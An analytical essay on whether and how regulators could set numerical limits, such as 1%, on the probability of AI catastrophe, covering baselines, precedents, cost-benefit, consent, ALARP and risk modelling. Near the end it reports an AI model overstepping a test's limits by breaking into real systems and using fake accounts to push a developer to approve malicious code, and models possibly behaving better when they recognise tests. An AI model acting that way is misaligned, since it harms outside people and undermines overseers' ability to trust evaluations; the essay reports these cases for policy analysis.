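Even if no other developer makes the same claim, it may be wrong. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on each of two models. If the safeguards are different, an attacker with access to both models has a 19% chance of getting past at least one set, so the second release nearly doubles the risk. It would add no risk only if every attack that worked on one model also worked on the other.

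The claim is even weaker for accidents and loss of control. If two companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping and doing catastrophic damage, the total risk is almost 2%, and each company contributes about half of it. The developer's model would add no risk only if the rival's model would cause the catastrophe in exactly the same circumstances.

The argument also depends on whether the rival will release its model. If the same regulator supervises both companies, it can reject that prediction and stop both releases, which makes the prediction false. The argument is stronger when the rival is abroad, and strongest when someone has already published the weights of an equally dangerous model, since no regulator can take those back.

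Greenblatt would reject the argument even then. He counts a risk in full even if another company's AI would have caused the same disaster, on the grounds that if three people shoot someone at the same moment, all three have committed murder. That is a reasonable view of blame, but a regulator who applied it could stop a careful company while a careless one abroad carries on. Greenblatt thinks a notably responsible company often shouldn't pause on its own, since it can use its models to reduce the risk from others.

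Existing definitions already imply different answers to this question, perhaps unintentionally. Anthropic's early definition covered only devastation that "wouldn't have occurred without" the model, which leaves plenty of room to argue that a rival's model would have enabled the same harm. SB 53 leaves much less room. It excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. So a Californian developer can cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a competitor's chatbot. SB 53's rule seems the better starting point for a regulator, possibly with an exception for models whose weights are already public.

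People can also lose the baseline when they copy a number from another industry. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction from AI, says the American nuclear regulator requires reactors to have less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people living nearby. A footnote in *Affirmative safety* explains that the 0.1% is a share of certain other risks that Americans already face. For example, if a person's yearly risk of dying in other accidents were 1 in 2,000, 0.1% of that would be 1 in 2 million. Reading the 0.1% as a plain probability would then overstate the permitted risk by a factor of 2,000.

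### In whose judgement

A "1% risk of catastrophe" from AI is somebody's degree of belief, given the evidence that person has seen. Nobody can work out the probability by counting past AI catastrophes, and informed people disagree widely about it.

*Affirmative safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10–25% in 2023. Two years later, his co-founder Ben Mann put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at between 0 and 10%, in an interview that the blog post *How I think developers of frontier AI systems and regulators* (2026) quotes. The same post reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's own impression is about 50%, but that he lowers this to 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. That adjustment more than halves his estimate without any new evidence about AI. All three estimates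 concern AI in general, and the questions differ a little.

A law with a 1% limit would have to specify whose estimate counts. It could use the developer's estimate, the regulator's, or the average or highest estimate from a panel. Greenblatt ties his limit to the views of safety researchers whom both companies and governments respect. That is more definite than most proposals, but the choice of researchers would largely determine the result.

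The law would also have to specify how to treat uncertainty about the estimate. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model is harmless, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the model's risk is 10%. The average is 1%, so the model just meets a 1% limit on the average estimate. If the law instead required 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, the model would fail, because the developer is only 90% confident of that.

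The proposed limits are all well below 10%, which makes all of this harder. Mann said in the same interview that people without training in forecasting are bad at estimating probabilities below 10%, and that even people with training find it difficult.

### Risk limits, capability limits and test scores

AI companies' documents contain three kinds of limit that are easy to confuse. For example, a model that answers 4% of the dangerous biology questions in a test does not necessarily meet a 5% limit on risk, because the two percentages measure different things.

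A risk threshold limits the probability of a stated harm over a stated period. A capability threshold concerns only what the model can do, and a benchmark limit is a score on a particular test.

Most companies' frameworks use capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the 2025 versions of these frameworks. Meta's had three levels, and the highest required the company to stop development if a model could "uniquely enable" at least one complete catastrophic scenario. Anthropic's and OpenAI's also described abilities, mostly in words, and the Institute noted that neither company explained how it chose its thresholds. Capability thresholds don't give the probability that anyone will be harmed, because two models with identical abilities can carry very different risks if one has filters and the other is free to download.

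xAI, which makes the Grok models, did use numbers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set out "quantitative thresholds" for its two main categories of risk. For biological and chemical misuse, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. For loss of control, it had to be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The version that followed in December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and also announced quantitative thresholds.

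These limits apply to benchmark results, so an answer rate of 1 in 20 does not mean a 5% risk of catastrophe. The risk could be much smaller, since most people who get an answer to one restricted question will never build a weapon. The limit could also be less protective than it looks. If each rewording of a question had a separate 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer. It is also hard to see why a model should count as under control if it lies 49% of the time but not if it lies 51% of the time.

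The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied either limit to a particular threat or safeguard. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, calls the limits "near-meaningless" and adds that xAI didn't keep to its own terms. For one coding model, xAI wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, although the limit made no exception for a model's intended use.

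Test scores are still useful evidence. But whether a low score on a biology test makes a catastrophe unlikely depends on how well the test covers the abilities an attacker would need, how many people would try to misuse the model, what else they could use and what happens if they succeed. The formula for biological attacks in the previous section is an attempt to combine some of these factors.

A regulator could also use a risk threshold once, in advance, to decide where to set the capability threshold. It would estimate how capable a model would have to be before its risk without extra safeguards exceeded 1%, and require safeguards from that point on. Developers would then only have to measure capability, which they can do fairly well. The risk estimate would still be uncertain, but the regulator would make it openly and for all companies at once, instead of each company producing a convenient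 number shortly before a release. The disadvantage is that the capability threshold goes out of date when attackers find new methods or the safeguards turn out to be weak.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves more of the decision about acceptable risk to companies and does not give them a probability to meet. In the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase, companies that sign the code must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, justify them and leave a safety margin.

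### Where the numbers come from

People were already discussing numerical limits on AI risk in 2023. That year the Future of Life Institute published a scorecard of 17 proposals and policies for governing AI. A proposal got a tick under "Quantitative risk bounds?" if it defined numerical limits on the risk or harm from an AI system. The four that did were an open letter calling for an AI treaty, the Ditchley Declaration, the institute's own proposal and Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development. None of the American, British, European or Chinese government documents on the list did.

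The scorecard doesn't mention 1%, and a proposal could get a tick without containing a number. In its own plan, the Future of Life Institute (2023) wanted national authorities to approve an assessment "bounding risk of major harm below authorized levels", but let the authorities choose the levels. Its updated plan, *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), also left them open. Yudkowsky's proposal presumably got a tick because a ban leaves no risk to limit.

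Explicit probabilities came from individual researchers, mostly from 2024 onwards:

| Proposal | Harm | Period | What the limit covers | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage | A set period of deployment | One AI system | 1 in 1,000, as an example |
| *Affirmative safety* | A major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons | Not stated | One developer's practices | 1 in 100,000, as an example |
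| Buhl and colleagues | At least 1,000 deaths | One year | One AI system | 1 in 10 million, in a sample |
| Greenblatt | Existential catastrophe | Forever | The whole industry | 1 in 400 |
| *How I think developers of frontier AI systems and regulators* | Extinction or another extremely bad outcome | Not stated | One AI system | 1 in 1 million |

The limits don't get stricter as the harm gets worse. For an event that killed exactly 1,000 people, the sample limit by Buhl and colleagues would allow 0.0001 expected deaths a year. The 2026 blog post, by a self-described layperson who wants a strict global law, would allow about 8,000 expected deaths for each new system. The authors didn't use a common scale, and several offered their numbers only as illustrations.

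None of the five proposes 1%. Greenblatt comes closest, saying he is sympathetic to a figure like 1% in place of his own. The 2026 post uses 1% as an example of a risk that is plainly too high. The figure doesn't seem to come from a single author or a calculation, and it probably appeals mainly because it is round and easy to remember.

No AI law in force sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, and no bill appears to have included one either. The three American state laws refer to a "foreseeable and material" risk without attaching a probability to it, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion-dollar disaster is material. *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, found that no major jurisdiction had publicly decided on an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. It argues that this decision is political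 and that governments can't leave it to engineers or to companies certifying themselves.

Nonbinding documents also leave risk thresholds undefined. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, assigns no specific risk tolerances, and recommends that a project's board set them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a federal law left the definitions of thresholds and the methods of measurement largely to the government.

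California's law doesn't require developers to reduce the catastrophic risks they find. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) gives this as a reason not to use the law as a national model. A developer must publish its safety framework, follow it and summarise its risk assessments honestly. If it estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe and its framework allowed that, it could apparently publish the estimate and release the model the same day.

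## How a numerical limit could be justified

A legislator who proposed a 1% limit would have to explain why it shouldn't be 5% or 0.01%. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looked at how regulators in other industries chose their limits. Most regulators seem to have copied a number from another industry or country, and few worked out systematically whether the benefits were worth the risk. A government could also base its limit on what people would agree to, or on how dangerous the alternatives are. For AI, these approaches lead to very different limits.

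### Precedent

The argument from precedent is that a society should treat similar dangers alike. If Britain won't tolerate a certain chance of a chemical plant killing 50 people, it shouldn't tolerate a higher chance of an AI model killing as many.

The best-known British limits are in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 2001. It treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for the public, who have the risk imposed on them. HSE considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. The document also proposes that an industrial site's risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year.

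One in 5,000 is 0.02%, so a limit of 1% a year would be 50 times looser, for an event of roughly the size that California's law counts as a catastrophe. Larger disasters should presumably have stricter limits. If the permitted yearly probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths $N$, the British figure implies

$$F(N) = \frac{1}{5000}\times\frac{50}{N} = \frac{0.01}{N}$$

On this scale, the limit for an accident that kills one person is 1% a year. For an event that kills all eight billion people, it would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. Some regulators are stricter. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less likely.

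Nobody could show that an AI model meets a limit of 1 in 800 billion. HSE chose its figure for explosions and toxic releases, and it probably can't be extended as far as extinction. Even for factories, the figure is less firm than it looks. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, says that inspectors don't currently enforce reductions in risks that are purely "societal", meaning risks of many deaths at once.

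American nuclear regulation offers a precedent closer to 1%. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* reports limits of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. The paper describes these as requirements for operators, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals are policy targets, which it uses to judge whether plants need new rules. If each of the roughly 95 reactors in the United States only just met the limit for core damage, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be nearly 1% a year.

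But core damage does not necessarily hurt anyone. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island melted about half of a reactor core without killing anybody, as far as investigators could tell. A large release is a better comparison for an AI catastrophe, and the national figure for large releases would be about 1 in 10,000 a year.

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance, any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. European guidance explains how engineers arrived at this number. Serious accidents had been happening about once every million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Engineers wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited the total probability of serious accidents from system faults to 1 in 10 million per flight-hour.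 They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this total equally among them.

An AI regulator could copy the last step by dividing a total risk budget among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. But the first step requires a historical rate, and there have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate one.

The main objection to basing a limit on precedent is that the precedents disagree. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A legislator could find support for almost any number in that range, though none of the regulators in these industries and countries accepts anything close to 1%. AI might also bring much larger benefits than a chemical plant, and someone who expects that will ask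 why both should have the same limit.

### Costs and benefits

Under cost-benefit analysis, a risk is acceptable if its benefits are worth more than the expected harm. To compare deaths with money, American agencies use the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $13.7 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024.

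Now suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of killing all 340 million Americans. The expected loss is

$$0.01 \times 340\text{ million} \times \$13.7\text{ million} \approx \$47\text{ trillion}$$

This is about a year and a half of American economic output, or $137,000 per person. But a technology that brings benefits every year could be worth that much. At a discount rate of 3%, $137,000 today is equivalent to about $4,100 a year forever, which is a little under 5% of output per person. If the model made Americans permanently 5% richer, and they faced the 1% risk only once, the benefit would just about justify the risk. If they faced the risk every year, each person would need an extra $137,000 a year, but the economy produces only about $90,000 per person annually.

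The weak point of this calculation is the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from small risks, such as the extra pay workers want for slightly dangerous jobs. Someone who would accept $137 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death might refuse any sum for a 50% chance. The calculation also leaves out people outside the United States and people not yet born.

The economist Charles Jones built a model of the same trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can use it for as long as they like, then switch it off for good and keep the income they have reached. They choose the number of years $T$ that maximises

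$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly risk, $c_0$ is what people consume today and $u(c)$ is their wellbeing when they consume $c$. The first factor is the probability that they are still alive after $T$ years. The best time to stop is when

$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta} = 10$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for Americans today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. When it reaches ten, another year of 10% growth is no longer worth a 1% chance of death.

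How quickly it gets there depends on risk aversion, which economists write as $\gamma$:

| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | Value of each further doubling of income | Years of using AI | Final income | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the one before | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | Half the one before | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter of the one before | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

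So people in the first row would accept a one in three chance of killing everyone to become 55 times richer, while those in the second would stop after less than five years. Economists use values of $\gamma$ throughout this range, and nobody knows which is right when the risk is extinction. The model therefore can't justify 1% over, say, 4%.

Whatever the level of risk aversion, switching the AI on isn't worth it unless the growth rate is more than six times the yearly risk, because a year of life is already worth six years of consumption. A risk of 1% a year would require growth above 6%. If AI added only 2% a year, the highest yearly risk worth taking would be about 0.3%.

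Jones also considers AI that cures diseases and lengthens lives, and finds that even cautious people would then accept much larger risks. Extra income becomes less useful as people get richer, but an extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way. Around 60 million people die every year, so if AI could prevent most of those deaths, a long delay would also lead to many deaths.

These results still depend on guesses about how much AI will achieve, and on counting extinction only as the deaths of people alive today. Anyone who thinks future generations matter will want a much lower limit. Even ordinary benefits are hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used company revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to ships. They argue that this method would work badly for AI because fundamental scientific advances may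 never appear in any company's revenue.

### Consent

Cost-benefit analysis can justify a risk that most of the people exposed to it would refuse. A limit could instead be based on the principle that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their agreement, or the agreement of someone entitled to speak for them. Airline passengers accept some risk of a crash when they buy a ticket, but people can't opt out of an AI catastrophe by not using AI.

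People seem to accept much larger risks when they choose them. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that these risks were about 1,000 times larger. About 1% of those who climb above base camp on Mount Everest die there. Dividing that by 1,000 gives 1 in 100,000, which happens to be the illustrative limit in *Affirmative safety* for AI systems escaping human control. This calculation is very rough, because few people would climb Everest at all and later researchers disputed Starr's ratio. HSE's limits for workers and the public differ by only a factor of ten.

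A more direct method is to survey people. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, on 30 activities and technologies. The respondents generally thought the existing risks were too high, but they would accept more risk from those with greater benefits.

Pollsters usually ask about attitudes to AI rather than probabilities. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% of American adults thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute campaigns for this position, and "proven safe" could mean a 1% risk to one respondent and no risk to another. Still, it would be hard to present the result as public consent to a 1% chance of extinction.

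Getting everybody's consent is impossible. If even one person in a million refused to accept any risk, 8,000 people would have a veto. Somebody has to decide for everyone, and Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should. They cite the risk researchers Eirik Abrahamsen and Terje Aven, who argued in 2012 that authorities rather than industry should define acceptable risk, because most of the harm may fall on people outside the company.

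A company's incentive to prevent a disaster can be much smaller than the public's. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys it costs its shareholders $10 billion on average. A 1% chance of killing every American costs Americans $47 trillion, by the calculation above, or almost 5,000 times as much. Behrens and Özcan looked at other dangerous industries, including nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it.

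Governments don't represent everybody at risk either. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if Congress accepted a 1% chance of extinction, it would do so for billions of people who can't vote in American elections. This is a good argument for setting the limit internationally or, failing that, for a stricter national one. But relying on consent is a problem for bans too, because a ban also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI could have found.

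### Comparison with the alternatives

In the arguments so far, the alternative to a dangerous AI model is a safe world without it. Some researchers think a safe world is no longer an option. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published a proposal called Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China would ban runaway AI progress, check each other's compliance and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until about 2040.

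In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of "total catastrophe" at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His colleagues' estimates differ, and none of them can prove theirs. He still calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of, because he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

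A regulator with a 1% limit on the total risk would have to reject Plan A, an unrestrained race, and perhaps even a complete shutdown, if the shutdown was likely to collapse. If the limit ruled out every option, the regulator would still have to choose one.

Some people would stop anyway. They would say that an AI regulator should act like an inspector who closes a dangerous bridge even though some drivers will take a worse road. The regulator is responsible for what it approves, and a foreign company that carries on is responsible for its own actions. A firm limit would also give everyone a strong reason to look for a safer option than those available now. Some critics of Plan A want more than a ban on dangerous training, because they fear that researchers will otherwise publish a method efficient enough for people to build superhuman AI on modest hardware.

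Kokotajlo has some sympathy for a shutdown but doubts that it would last. A new president might abandon it, or a secret project might continue while everyone else had stopped. Suppose a shutdown has a 1% risk of catastrophe if it holds, and a 60% risk if it collapses and the race resumes. If $h$ is the probability that it holds, the total risk is

$$0.01h + 0.6(1-h)$$

This is below Plan A's 15% only if $h$ is above about 76%. The 1% and 60% are made up, but they show that two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about stopping, because one trusts international agreements more. Kokotajlo says he might switch to advocating a shutdown if it proved more feasible and stable than Plan A.

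Kokotajlo's estimate also covers a whole course of events. Under a limit of 1% per release, a regulator could approve every step of Plan A, and the total risk could still reach 15% after sixteen releases with independent risks.

The blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the plan as a floor against which people can compare a politician's proposal. A government could turn this into a rule by allowing a course of action only if no safer one is available. But such a rule would set no upper limit on risk. A 40% risk would be acceptable if every alternative looked worse, and a company that wants to release a model can usually argue that a rival would do more damage.

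Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project, reportedly set an upper limit on catastrophic risk. In 1942, physicists working on the bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all life. The novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Compton in a 1959 magazine article. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. A 1% limit is more than 3,000 times looser. Compton feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but he wrote in his 1956 memoir that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity.

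The number itself is doubtful. It comes from Buck's article, 17 years after the event. Hans Bethe, who did some of the early calculations, later denied that it had ever been a matter of probability, because he had found that ignition was impossible. A 1946 report by three Los Alamos physicists doesn't give a probability either. They compared the energy that a spreading reaction would produce with the energy it would lose, and found that it would lose more. (Some later accounts changed the figure to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.)

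If Bethe was right, the physicists never needed to decide how much risk of extinction to accept, because they could show by calculation that the danger wasn't real. AI developers can't do a similar calculation, so the story is little help in choosing a numerical limit for them.

### What ALARP adds to a limit

Under a 1% limit, a developer that has reduced its estimated risk to 0.99% has no reason to reduce it further. British regulators avoid this problem by combining limits with ALARP. Above an upper limit, the activity is intolerable, however expensive it would be to make it safer. Below a lower limit, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, ALARP requires the company to keep making the activity safer. Burnup and Smith, two British safety consultants, note that industry widely uses HSE's 2001 figures for these limits.

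HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* (2025) sets out how inspectors should apply the test to each safety case individually. They can usually start by checking whether the company follows current good practice relevant to its plant. AI has less established good practice, so an AI regulator would more often have to compare costs and benefits itself.

Suppose a new filter would halve the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. On average it would save half a life a year, worth about $7 million at the American value of a life. Suppose also that the regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate once it is ten times the benefit, which is near the top of the range in British practice. The developer must then install the filter unless it costs more than about $70 million a year, even though the yearly chance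 of such an attack was already far below 1%.

A factor of ten may be reasonable for AI. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that the judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". For extinction, though, the sums get very large. A 1 in a million chance of killing every American has an expected cost of $4.7 billion, so with a factor of ten the developer would have to spend up to $47 billion to remove it. A lower boundary on risk would let the developer eventually stop making reductions, but the regulator would have to justify that number as well.

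Koessler and colleagues report that critics find ALARP vague and think it encourages too much caution and holds back innovation. The vagueness matters more in a new industry, where the company and the inspector may disagree about how much a safeguard reduces the risk. ALARP therefore works best for comparing safeguards with testable effects. It can't replace the upper limit, because a company could install every affordable safeguard and still have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

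### Is 1% the right ceiling?

A 1% limit is easiest to justify as a ceiling, with developers still required to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so that nobody treats 0.9% as good enough. Even that ceiling would rule out the levels of risk that Kokotajlo and several AI company leaders have described. People might also be able to apply it, because experts can perhaps tell a 10% risk from a 1% risk, while hardly anyone could tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million for an event that has never happened. If the government sets the ceiling in advance, a company can't wait for its estimate and then decide that this much risk is acceptable.

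But 1% is very high for a risk of killing everyone. A little under 1% of Americans die each year, so a 1% chance of extinction within a year would roughly double the average American's risk of dying in that year. That risk would be 100 times the British limit for a member of the public and ten times the limit for workers in dangerous jobs. Under Jones's model, it is acceptable only if AI brings extraordinary growth or much longer lives, and the model leaves out future generations. The case that 1% is far too high for extinction seems clearly stronger than the case for it. For an incident that kills 50 people, 1% is still 50 times the British limit for such an incident, but large benefits could plausibly make up for the extra risk.

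Other people would rather have no number, a view that predates AI. In its report on the tolerability of nuclear risk, HSE recalled that many experts had thought such risks too uncertain to quantify and too difficult for the public to understand. HSE disagreed, and held that people should be told accurately about the risks they face. The experts' point about uncertainty is stronger for AI, where almost every estimate rests on judgement, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies would have a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They conclude that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions about AI but not determine them.

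A limit on the total probability of catastrophe also faces a political objection. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues for narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks, because broad ones could leave advanced AI in the hands of a small group. A limit on total risk is about as broad as a restriction can be. With narrow restrictions, a government might instead require a particular level of protection against biological misuse without setting a limit on total risk.

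Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already decide how much danger is acceptable every time they release a model, usually without saying so. A regulator that approved models without giving a number would also be accepting some total risk, and the public would have no figure to object to.

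## How a regulator could check the estimate

A regulator can't observe a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, so it has to check how the developer arrived at the figure. Developers would normally split each route to catastrophe into steps, estimate each step from tests, incident records or expert judgement, and then combine the estimates. The regulator can redo the arithmetic quickly, but will find it much harder to check whether the inputs are right and whether the developer left out a route.

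### From steps to a probability

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) calls this method risk modelling. The developer first writes out a scenario, the chain of causes that leads from a hazard to a harm. It then estimates how likely each step is and how bad the outcome would be.

Suppose a developer wants to know how likely attackers are to use its model to shut down a power grid in winter and kill more than 1,000 people. It might fill in a table like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

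| Step | Central estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers make a serious attempt with the model | 2 a year | 0.5 to 8 a year | Records of past attempts |
| They get past the model's safeguards | 10% | 2.5% to 40% | Red-team tests |
| They then take control of the grid | 5% | 1% to 25% | Exercises on a copy of the control network |
| The blackout kills more than 1,000 people | 2% | 0.4% to 10% | Expert judgement and past blackouts |

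Multiplying the central estimates gives 0.0002 deadly blackouts a year, which is a yearly probability of about 0.02%.

Suppose the developer is 90% sure that each true value lies within its range. If all four values were at the top of their ranges, the risk would be 8% a year, but that is very unlikely if the errors are unrelated. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random combinations of the values. About 90% of the combinations would give a risk between 0.001% and 0.4% a year, below a 1% limit. The average would be about 0.1%, five times the 0.02% calculated from the central estimates, because a few very bad combinations raise it. A developer that reported only the 0.02% would understate the route's risk implied by its own ranges.

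The errors may well be related. If the model is more capable than the tests showed, more attackers will try, more of them will get past the safeguards, and more of those will get into the grid. In the extreme case all four values are high together, and the top of the range goes back up to 8%. So whether this route meets a 1% limit depends largely on how closely related the errors are assumed to be, which the table doesn't show. Touzet and colleagues complain that public work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

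They also complain that most public estimates measure only what a model can do, which is one input to a table like this. The published scenarios usually cover one kind of risk and rarely trace it through to the harm.

More complete models of misuse have begun to appear. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by several of the same researchers, contains nine models of cyberattacks, each divided into steps. Human experts, and AI models playing the role of experts, used scores on hacking benchmarks to estimate the number of attackers, how often they would attack, how often they would succeed, and how much damage they would do. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined these estimates.

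The Forecasting Research Institute took a simpler approach in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) by asking experts for the final probability. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% with strong safeguards. Most of the experts thought models wouldn't reach that level until after 2030, but testing showed that one already had. This was the only part of the forecast that anyone could check, so the error is a reason to treat the 1.5% with caution.

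Touzet and colleagues also compared how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations use risk models. They found that mature industries often make risk modelling compulsory and tie it to international standards. They also found that all five industries combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet in a specified situation however unlikely it is. For example, a reactor must have emergency cooling even if its designers consider a burst pipe improbable.

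Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to use both. Under their proposal, developers would model their risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. But they admit that deterministic guarantees are hard to give for current AI, because developers train these systems without designing their inner workings and can't fully explain their behavior.

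### What tests and incident records can show

Suppose a developer runs a test $n$ times and the model never fails. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of such a clean record would be

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model fails in 1% of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent trials is just under 5%. So about 300 independent trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, at 95% confidence. If the model fails once, the developer needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the limit of one in ten million in the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues would require about 30 million.

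This is a failure rate per trial, not a yearly risk of catastrophe. A model that handles a million similar tasks a year and fails at 1% of them fails 10,000 times. To show by counting catastrophes alone that the yearly risk is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 years of use without one. A single year without a catastrophe supports only the claim that there are fewer than about three a year. Tests can therefore help fill in the second row of the table above, but a developer still needs the rest of the table.

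The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single trial. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its clean record is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it recognises 90% of the tests, only 30 of the 300 trials are informative, and 30 clean trials support a failure rate below about 10%. The developer usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognised, so it can't reliably correct for this.

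In nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training improved the models or the models noticed that they were in a test. If the organisation that ran the exercise and the company that trained the models can't agree, a regulator will struggle to settle the question from a written safety case.

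Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. That range applies only to the exercise, in which the institute had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

A different weakness of ability tests is that the model may pass too many of them. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what the model could do, but didn't find one. It said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement rested partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

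A regulator who uses incident records doesn't have to judge whether a test is realistic, but someone has to find the incidents first. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, the company found a batch that the search had missed, containing a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, through 481 million records of many kinds, which found the same four cases and no others as severe.

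A regulator that sees an incident rate in a safety case should ask what the developer divided by. Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. A developer could report either rate, and the second looks more than 2,000 times safer. Neither is much use for predicting the next incident, because all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet and the models had been told that they were in a simulation.

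### When the argument itself is wrong

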